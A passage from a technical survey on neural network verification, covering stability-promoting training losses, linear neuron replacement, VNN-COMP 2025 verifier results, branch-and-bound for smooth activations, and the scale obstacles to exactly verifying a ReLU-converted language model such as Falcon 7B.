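The share of zeros counts everything below the threshold, while the share of unstable neurons counts only what lies close to it. For pre-activations with a standard normal distribution and r = 0.1, the results are:

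| Threshold b | Zeros | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 1.1% |

Raising the threshold adds zeros both from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2, but the first change makes more neurons unstable and the second removes case splits. In this model, a network with 2.3 percent zeros has as few unstable neurons as one with 97.7 percent.

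In Llama, shifting the ReLU threshold from 0 to 1 would probably keep more neurons fixed over a region. Only about 5 percent of the pre-activations lie above 1, so fewer probably lie near 1 than near 0. But this distribution is from before the shift, and fine-tuning could move pre-activations back toward the new threshold. Mirzadeh and colleagues report the shifted model's accuracy and how often its neurons are zero, but not how many stay fixed over a region. Llama's gated block would also still contain a product, which a verifier can't handle by splitting ReLUs alone.

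The growing penalty on activations in *ProSparse* may do less for stability than one would expect from its 89 percent zeros. Once a gate pre-activation reaches zero on an input, neither the penalty nor the ordinary training loss pushes it lower on that input. Weight changes from other inputs may still leave the neuron with a wide margin, but neither loss directly rewards one. A loss that does has to use the range of the pre-activation over the region, as the RS loss by Xiao and colleagues does.

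## Fine-tuning a ReLU network so that fewer neurons need case splits

An engineer can add terms to the fine-tuning or distillation loss that encourage each neuron to stay either active or inactive throughout the input region. In small image classifiers, one such term cut the number of unstable neurons, which can switch between the two states, by 35 to 92 percent. It made the solver 1.6 to 13 times as fast, while test accuracy fell by 0.3 to 10 percentage points. Those classifiers used ReLU from the start of training, so the results are only indirect evidence about converted networks.

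For a conversion, the loss could have three parts:

```
loss = imitation loss + λ₁ · (sum of |w| over all weights)
                      + λ₂ · (sum of −tanh(1 + u·l) over all neurons)
```

The imitation loss compares the converted network with the original, for example by KL divergence. The second term pushes weights toward zero. The third is the RS loss (for ReLU stability), which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its l and u are lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation over the region around a training input. Interval arithmetic gives these bounds at every training step. Xiao and colleagues used an ordinary label loss on adversarial examples instead of the imitation loss.

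### How the RS loss works

The product u·l is negative only when the bounds leave the neuron unstable. The loss uses a hyperbolic tangent, which changes smoothly, because a count of unstable neurons changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The table applies the loss to three neurons from the previous section's examples.

| Range of the pre-activation | u·l | RS loss | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
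| −0.9 to −0.1 | 0.09 | −0.797 | Yes |
| −0.7 to 0.1 | −0.07 | −0.731 | No |
| −7 to 1 | −7 | 1.000 | No |

The loss is −0.762 when one bound is exactly zero, and this value separates stable neurons from unstable ones. For the neuron between −0.7 and 0.1, the loss changes seven times as fast with u as with l, so training mainly lowers the upper bound, the one closer to zero. Once the neuron is stably off, the loss keeps pushing its bounds further below zero until the tanh levels off. This leaves a margin between the upper bound and zero, which the activation penalty in *ProSparse* does not provide.

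For the third neuron, the tanh is almost flat at −6, so the RS loss hardly changes when u changes. The loss therefore does almost nothing to stabilize a neuron with very wide bounds. It also depends on how the weights are scaled. Dividing this neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten lowers the RS loss from 1.000 to −0.731, even though the network's function is unchanged and the neuron is just as unstable.

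### Sparse weights

Before adding the RS loss, Xiao and colleagues made the weights sparse. They trained their digit classifier, which had about 4,800 ReLUs, on adversarial examples with ε = 0.1. Each row of the table adds one technique to those above it. ReLU pruning replaces rarely switching neurons, as described in the previous section.

| Training | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Unstable neurons | Average solving time |
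|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 seconds |
| + penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22 seconds |
| + removal of weights below 0.001 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 12 seconds |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6 seconds |
| + RS loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 seconds |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others. It covers only the first 100 test images, with a time limit of an hour per image, whereas the other rows cover all 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each. The average counts each image that timed out at the full limit, and 77 of the 100 images in the first row timed out. With a 120-second limit, that row's average would have been below 120 seconds, so the fall from 2,970 to 22 seconds overstates the speedup. The rise in proofs is more impressive than it looks, because the first network had 30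 times as long per image.

Relufication produces zero activations but can leave every weight in place. A zero activation removes a neuron's contribution only for the inputs that turn the neuron off, whereas a zero weight removes a connection for every input.

Sparse weights help a verifier in two ways. Smaller weights narrow the range of each pre-activation, which is probably why the weight penalty removed two thirds of the unstable neurons. Zero weights also shorten the linear program. Deleting the smallest weights barely changed the number of unstable neurons, but it halved the solving time and cut the setup time from 79 to 19 seconds. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, also use sparse weights, along with tighter bounds, to keep verification of power-grid classifiers tractable.

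However, *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cautions that sparse weights do not necessarily make activations zero or stable, especially in convolutional networks.

### What the RS loss gains and costs

Xiao and colleagues repeated the last step for larger perturbations and for CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the result without and with the RS loss, and all other measures are the same.

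| Data and ε | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Unstable neurons | Solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.9% → 98.7% | 91.6% → 94.3% | 278 → 101 | 6.4 → 0.5 |
| Digits, 0.2 | 98.4% → 98.1% | 86.5% → 89.8% | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.8% → 97.3% | 78.0% → 80.7% | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.6% → 61.1% | 45.5% → 45.9% | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 |
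| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.7% → 40.5% | 7.1% → 20.3% | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 |

For digits, solving became 4 to 13 times as fast, and accuracy barely fell. These figures exclude setup, in which the verifier computes its bounds. With setup included, the time per image at ε = 0.1 fell from 16 to 5.5 seconds, a speedup of about threefold instead of 13-fold. Weighting the RS loss more heavily made solving 65 times as fast as with no RS loss, but lowered accuracy by one point.

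The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, the RS loss nearly tripled the share of images proved robust, but accuracy fell by ten points and the network probably became less robust. Attacks failed on 31.3 percent of the images without the RS loss and on 26.8 percent with it, and the verifier found counterexamples showing that the second network was robust on at most 22.7 percent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons. A version trained with looser bounds that took less computation seems a better compromise, since it kept 46.2 percent accuracy and 278 unstable neurons, and the verifier still proved 18.9 percent of the images robust.

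The number of unstable neurons predicts solving time only roughly. The last CIFAR-10 network took 22 seconds with 54 unstable neurons, while the first digit classifier took half a second with 101. In the first row, the number of unstable neurons fell by 177. Under the worst-case formula in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), this divides the search by 2¹⁷⁷, but the measured time fell only by a factor of 13.

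### Other ways to encourage stability

In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues tested 18 training methods with three verifiers. One of their own methods, bias shaping, finds the neurons closest to being stable and shifts only their biases. For the neuron whose input ranges from −0.7 to 0.1, lowering the bias by 0.1 is enough to keep it off. In the best cases, the verifiers solved five times as many problems and ran 14 times as fast, without a loss of test accuracy.

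The RS loss has to assume a particular ε, and its benefit can disappear when the verifier uses another. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore works without bounds. For each training input, the method searches the region for a second input that changes the neurons' behavior as much as possible. The loss rewards similar behavior on the two inputs, measured in each layer by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of pre-activations. This is an imperfect substitute for counting changes of state, since the vectors (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) have a cosine of 0.9998 even though the second neuron has switched.

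Liu and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters for ε = 0.3 and verified it at several sizes of perturbation:

| Loss | Test accuracy | Stable neurons at 0.2 | Proved at 0.2 | Proved at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS loss | 99.3% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Consistency loss | 99.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Both | 98.8% | 78.9% | 88.5% | 38.9% |

The RS loss may have performed poorly here because of how Liu and colleagues applied it. They also tested a smaller network that appears to have the same architecture as Xiao's. With the RS loss, only 1.4 percent of its neurons were stable at ε = 0.3, compared with about 98 percent in Xiao's version. Giving the loss a lower weight, or omitting the weight penalty and pruning, could explain the difference. The gain from combining the two losses is therefore more informative than the ranking.

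Another of their experiments is closer to conversion, although the classifiers already used ReLU before fine-tuning. They first trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on ordinary images, then fine-tuned them with each loss, keeping accuracy within the same range. The consistency loss gave the highest share of stable neurons, up to 80.1 percent in the largest network.

### Replacing unstable neurons with linear ones

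A verifier never has to split a neuron whose activation function is a straight line. Chen and colleagues start with an adversarially trained ReLU network and rank its neurons in two ways, by the number of images around which each neuron is unstable and by its influence on the output. They replace the ReLU with a line, az + b, in neurons that rank high for instability and low for influence. Further training then adjusts a and b separately for each neuron.

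Deleting a neuron sets a and b to zero, which usually fits the ReLU worse than choosing them freely. For a pre-activation z between −0.7 and 0.1, replacing the ReLU with zero causes an error of up to 0.1, while the line 0.125z + 0.044 is off by at most about 0.044. The line's error can grow without limit outside that range, so later training has to compensate for it on inputs that fall there.

With this method, an exact verifier could handle a CIFAR-10 network with 17 million parameters and proved 32.3 percent of the images robust at ε = 8/255. Before the replacement, some of the networks had so many unstable neurons that the verifier ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) explains the benefit theoretically by arguing that a line with a slope of at most 1 tightens the bound on how much the network can magnify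 a small change to its input.

Xu and colleagues object that verifiers need special support for such mixed layers, and Chen and colleagues did have to extend their verifier. The method is still appealing for converting a GELU network, because every activation function has to be replaced anyway. Some neurons could get a linear function and the rest a ReLU. However, the linear neurons would almost never output zero, so the network would be easier to verify but slower to run than one with only ReLUs.

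### Removing stable neurons

Before the main verification begins, a program can delete neurons that are stably off and merge those that are stably on, which shrinks the network without changing its outputs on the input region. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) does this with quick bounds and proves that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. Merging neurons that are only similar shrinks the network less. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) reports that 80 to 90 percent of the neurons remain if the error must have a formal bound.

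The reduced network matches the full one only on the region in question, so it can be used for one proof but cannot replace the deployed network. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and the later search by Serra and colleagues preserve the function on every valid input, so an engineer can deploy the smaller network.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that stability losses and linear replacement both change the network before verifying it. Its method does not change the network. Instead, as the verifier divides the problem, it looks for neurons that become stable within a part of the region. The objection matters less for a conversion because the conversion has already changed the network.

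### Training for verifiability in 2025 and 2026

Verification researchers now routinely vary how networks are trained. One benchmark in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a single ReLU architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained in three ways on three datasets. Two of the training methods aim to make verification easier, and networks on which they succeed have an advantage under the short time limit. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) compares six training methods and finds that the choice strongly affects how many neurons stay stable across many queries.

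Much of this work on image classifiers trains on bounds for the network's output, as De Palma's students did, and produces stable neurons as a by-product. Losses that target stability directly are also used in optimization. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trains small ReLU networks to imitate known mathematical functions so that a solver can search for the lowest output. This closely resembles distillation from a smooth teacher, except that the teacher is a formula and the input region is the function's whole domain.

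Tsay's stability penalty is the distance a neuron's bounds would have to shift to make it stable. This is 0.1 for the range −0.7 to 0.1, and 1 for the range −7 to 1. Unlike the gradient of the RS loss, its gradient does not shrink when the bounds are wide. Another penalty reduces the distance between the bounds, and in networks with three hidden layers of 25 neurons, it cut the number of unstable neurons from all 75 to between 32 and 43 on two test functions. The solver failed to finish within 30 minutes on the deepest networks trained without any penalty. The penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude, and with small weights they also lowered the average test error.

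The RS loss consistently did worse than Tsay's stability penalty. Tsay attributes this to the RS loss's weaker gradients, but the comparison gave both the same weights. The RS loss always lies between −1 and 1 per neuron and barely changed the test error at any weight, so a fair test would probably have to weight it more heavily.

### Adapting the method to a smooth network

The stability term can be added late in training. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used the RS loss only for the last 20 percent of training, and on digits they found that adding it late made no significant difference. But the last 20 percent on CIFAR-10 was still 50 epochs, far more than the single epoch that restored accuracy in the conversions by Shvetsov and colleagues. A conversion that aims for verifiability will probably need more training.

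The original network's lack of robustness could be a bigger problem, as it is for distillation. An imitation loss would train the converted network to reproduce the original's mistakes on slightly altered inputs, and the verifier would find counterexamples faster without proving much more. Fine-tuning would need to include correctly labeled adversarial examples, which would move the network further from the original.

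Depth is another difficulty because interval bounds can widen at every layer. The RS loss is almost flat when a wide range is centered on zero, so it could do very little for the later layers of a deep converted network. Starting with a tiny ε and raising it gradually might keep the bounds narrow enough for the loss to work. Tsay's penalty would avoid the flat region, but it would still act on bounds that may be much wider than the true ranges.

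## Whether exact verifiers can solve converted networks

Current exact verifiers can resolve nearly all verification queries about ReLU networks with a few hundred neurons, and many about image classifiers with a few million weights. A converted ResNet-18 is near the upper end of that range, and a converted language model is far beyond it. Some verifiers can also check a smooth network directly, which avoids any accuracy loss from conversion, but the search is not guaranteed to end.

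### What verifiers solved in the 2025 competition

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven tools performed on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related questions. The tools ran on rented computers of equal cost, with at most 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. Whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which could total at most six hours. That allows an average of up to 20 minutes per question in a benchmark with 18 questions, but less than two minutes in one with 200.

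The table shows results for α,β-CROWN, which came first. A question counts as settled if the tool found either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | ReLU | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | ReLU | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CORA (small images) | ReLU | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
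| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ReLU, residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | ReLU, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 (large photographs) | ReLU, max pooling | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Distribution shift (altered digits) | ReLU and sigmoid | 0.3 to 0.9 million | 792 | 72 of 72 |
| Power grids | ReLU, sigmoid, sine and products | up to 0.7 million | 22 to 402 | 63 of 69 |
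| Vision transformers (small photographs) | softmax and products | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The limit was 116 seconds per question for ACAS Xu, 20 for safeNLP, and 100 for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers.

Verifiers have improved a great deal on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The first attempts to answer verification queries about these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now answer all of the queries within the time limit.

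A verifier can settle a high share of questions with few proofs, because counterexamples also settle them. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 131 counterexamples and only 22 proofs. A network converted from one that was never trained on adversarial examples would probably give a similar result.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark is the closest match to the ResNet-18 that Shvetsov and colleagues converted, because the larger of its two networks has almost the same structure. The 64.5 percent result covers only the harder images, since the designers removed every image that a fast bounding method could already verify. But they had also used that method in training, which makes a network easier to verify, and an ordinary ResNet-18 would not have this advantage after conversion. De Palma's adversarially trained teachers, which were much smaller, had almost no certified images on CIFAR-10.

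Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters each, yet they have the lowest share of settled questions in the table. In another benchmark, which checks image generators, α,β-CROWN settled all 21 questions about networks with up to 68 million parameters. Some of these networks also contain a vision transformer, but only five inputs vary, so the verifier has a much smaller region to cover.

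### Wrong answers from verifiers

An exact method guarantees correct answers only if the program that implements it has no errors. One competition benchmark tests this with 50 properties that all have a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 but wrongly reported 12 of the other properties as proved, and a tool named CORA wrongly reported 18 as proved.

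Another tool, NNV, reported the most proofs on CIFAR-100, with 190 out of 200. At least 19 of these conflict with the results of α,β-CROWN, which reported counterexamples for 29 of the same 200 questions. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

Rounding complicates such disputes. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition a second time with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and NNV received penalties for 19 answers on CIFAR-100 under that scoring. They suggest that the competition might eventually require tools to output proofs that another program can check. Until then, it would be wise to run a second verifier before relying on a proof about a converted network.

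### Branch and bound on a smooth network

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits smooth functions into cases. It works in four steps:

1. Enclose every curved function between two straight lines and carry the resulting bounds through to the output.
2. If the bounds don't prove the property, estimate how much splitting each neuron's range would improve them, and choose the most promising neuron.
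3. Split that neuron's range in two and compute new bounds for each part.
4. Discard the parts where the property now holds, and repeat with the rest until none are left or time runs out.

A ReLU should be split at zero, where its two pieces meet. For a smooth function, the best place to split it depends on the range. GenBaB calculates in advance which point leaves the smallest area between the lines and stores the results in a table. This took 82 seconds for GELU, and the same table can be reused for every question about the network.

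The two functions differ in the upper line, which joins the ends of the curve in these examples. The table gives the line's largest error before and after one split, which is at zero in the first two rows and at 0.5 for GELU in the last.

| Range of the pre-activation | ReLU, before | ReLU, after | GELU, before | GELU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.341 | 0.075 |
| −0.7 to 0.1 | 0.088 | 0 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
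| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.014 |

For a neuron that can switch between on and off, GELU starts with a smaller error than ReLU, but one split makes ReLU exact. If the neuron is stable, meaning it always stays on or always stays off, ReLU is exact without a split, while GELU still has some error. Conversion therefore helps a verifier most when many neurons are stable or the property needs many splits. If few neurons are stable and the verifier has time for only a few splits, the original GELU network could be easier to verify.

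Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on adversarial examples, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. For each network, they removed images whose classification an attack could change and images that simple bounds could verify, then kept 100 of the rest. The table shows how many of these they verified with improved bounds alone and then with splitting added.

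| Activation | 4 layers of 100 neurons | 4 layers of 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 16 → 24 |
| Tanh | 25 → 49 | not tested |
| Sine | 4 → 60 | 4 → 22 |
| GELU | 44 → 82 | 27 → 39 |

Splitting helps every network, but it helps the wider ones much less. GenBaB's refinements did not help on the GELU network with 500-unit layers, where a simpler version that estimated improvements more crudely and always split ranges in the middle also verified 39 images. On a GELU version of a small residual network, with ε = 2/255, splitting raised the number of verified images from 24 to 74.

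The rows can't be used to rank the activation functions by difficulty, because each network has its own set of 100 images. A network on which simple bounds work well has more of its easy images removed before the test begins.

### What each route can guarantee

Suppose an engineer has a GELU image classifier and wants proofs of robustness. There are three ways to get them:

| Route | Network the proof covers | Search without a time limit | Accuracy lost |
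|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the smooth network | The original | May never end | None |
| Convert it to ReLU and verify | The converted network | Ends with an exact answer | Usually about a point or less in small classifiers |
| Train a small ReLU student and verify | The student | Ends with an exact answer | Depends on the student |

The second and third rows are for ReLU networks in which every part is piecewise linear. For these networks, the search ends at the latest when the verifier has split every unstable ReLU.

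With GELU, some error remains after every split. If the property holds by a clear margin, enough splits should make the error smaller than that margin, but if the worst input only just satisfies the property, the search could go on forever. GenBaB stops at the time limit and leaves such cases undecided. Its bounds also can't show that a property is false, so refuting one requires a separate search for a counterexample.

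This difference matters less in practice, because a verifier can run out of time on a ReLU network too. α,β-CROWN left 71 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions unanswered. A user with a 100-second limit gets no answer from a search that needs longer, even if it would eventually finish. The guarantee of an answer is most useful for small networks, where the verifier can finish in time.

Distilling into a student network takes advantage of this and can make verification much easier. For example, Neurify could verify the DAVE-2 student after failing to resolve any properties of the teacher.

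One of the 2025 benchmarks applies the same idea to checking the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone. The drone's equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the designers trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate them, leaving ReLU as the only nonlinear function in the problem. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs apply only to the approximation, as they would with any student network.

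To measure the effect of conversion on verification, one would have to verify the same classifier before and after conversion, using the same images, ε, verifier and time limit. GenBaB's experiments come close, but Shi and colleagues trained a separate network for each activation function and included no ReLU network of the same shape. Since α,β-CROWN accepts both GELU and ReLU, an engineer could run this comparison on any small converted classifier. The comparison should start from a classifier trained on adversarial examples because otherwise, as Shi and colleagues point out, proofs are possible only for much smaller perturbations.

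It is sensible to try verifying the smooth network directly first, because this needs no retraining. Converting the network to ReLU becomes attractive if the verifier leaves many properties undecided, especially if fine-tuning can also make neurons stable. Distilling it into a smaller student makes most sense when the original is too large for either approach.

### Approximate verification of transformers

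In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe their verifier as the first for transformers. It encloses every operation between linear bounds to try to prove that a text classifier's predicted class stays the same when the vectors of selected words change slightly. They didn't attempt exact verification because it is already out of reach for many plain ReLU networks.

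Attention is the hardest part to enclose, because it multiplies quantities that both vary. Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1. Shi, Zhang and colleagues enclose their product between two planes:

```
0 ≤ x·y ≤ x
```

These bounds are valid but loose. At x = y = 1, the product is 1 and the lower bound is 0. An equally valid pair of planes is:

```
x + y − 1 ≤ x·y ≤ y
```

This lower bound is exact at x = y = 1, but at x = y = 0 it is −1, whereas the first pair is exact there. Taking the better bound at every point reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.25. But the result is no longer a plane, and carrying several planes through every product would make the computation grow exponentially.

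Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use ReLU to get around this. The larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), so the better lower bound in the example is ReLU(x + y − 1). Verifiers already have good methods for enclosing a ReLU between straight lines, and these now apply to products. One version chooses between the planes with a simple rule, while a slower version searches for the combination that gives the tightest bounds on the output. GenBaB similarly blends the two planes and adjusts the proportions.

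Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested their method on ten small transformers for sentiment analysis, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. On most of the 1,400 tasks, it was more precise than the method from 2020 and took an acceptable amount of time. The method is still approximate, so it may fail to prove robustness even where the network is robust.

These ReLUs are used in the verifier's bounds, but the transformer itself still computes ordinary products. The method therefore does not provide the exactness that a piecewise linear network would.

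Splitting can rule out some false alarms. Shi, Jin and colleagues tested GenBaB on four vision transformers with ReLU in their feed-forward blocks, again on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255 and without the easiest images. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack failed, which is the most that any verifier could verify.

| Vision transformer | Bounds only | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting all functions | Attack failed |
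|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Splitting only the ReLUs raised the number of verified images from 22 to 235, and also splitting the products, exponentials and other functions added just seven more. Converting a transformer's feed-forward blocks to ReLU could therefore be useful even though its attention would still not be piecewise linear. But GenBaB can split GELU too, and these experiments didn't include a GELU version of the network, so they don't show that the conversion would make verification easier.

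The networks are also very small. The vision transformers in the 2025 competition have two or three layers, classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and use batch normalization instead of LayerNorm. Converting a pretrained transformer would not produce a network like these.

### The size of a converted language model

Falcon 7B is the better candidate of the two language models that Mirzadeh and colleagues converted, because its feed-forward blocks have no gate. It has 32 layers with 18,176 feed-forward neurons each, or 581,632 ReLUs per token. Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, or 352,256 ReLUs per token. Falcon's dimensions imply 2.6 billion weights in the down projections. Skipping 94 percent of them would save 2.5 billion operations per token, which matches the saving that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported.

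The input region determines how many of these ReLUs matter. If only the last token's vector varies, the neurons at all earlier tokens are constant, and 581,632 ReLUs remain. If the first of 100 tokens varies, the neurons at all later tokens can change too, and the number rises to 58 million.

Verifiers can already handle a network with more ReLUs than Falcon has for one token. VGG16 has about 13.6 million, 23 times as many, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it.

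This is probably because few of VGG16's ReLUs can change state in these questions. Some questions let only one pixel vary. Each first-layer neuron takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. Other questions let every pixel vary, but the changes may be tiny. In Falcon, by contrast, changing a token's vector can affect all 18,176 of that token's neurons in the first layer.

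Even a small share of unstable neurons would be a problem. If only 1 percent of Falcon's ReLUs for one token were unstable, the verifier would have about 5,800 to split. The verifier that Xiao and colleagues used in 2018 ran out of time on most images when about 1,500 ReLUs were unstable, even with an hour per image. Today's tools are much faster, but the number of cases can double with each added unstable neuron.

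Memory would be an obstacle before any splitting began. Falcon's weights alone take up about 28 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic, more than the GPUs in the competition can hold. For every neuron it might split, GenBaB also stores a lower and an upper bound as linear functions of the input. A token's vector in Falcon has 4,544 entries, so the bounds for one varying token would need another 21 gigabytes. With 100 varying tokens, there would be 100 times as many neurons and 100 times as many inputs. The bounds would then take up roughly 200 terabytes, but only about half of that would be needed, since later tokens can't affect earlier ones. A different method could store less, but it would probably have looser bounds or need more computation.

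Exact verifiers still could not give an exact answer for Falcon, because its attention and normalization are not piecewise linear even after conversion. Somani's circuit proof avoided these obstacles only by fixing the attention weights and checking individual prompts.

The safeNLP benchmark takes a more practical approach to language by using a ReLU network to classify sentence vectors from a large pretrained model. The vectors are reduced to 30 entries, and the network has 128 hidden neurons. Each question covers the smallest box that contains the vectors of a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 questions within 20 seconds each, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples.

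Such a proof covers only the small classifier. It doesn't apply to a new paraphrase whose vector lies outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence. But the classifier is small enough for an exact verifier to solve, and its designers could use ReLU from the start, so they didn't need to convert it.
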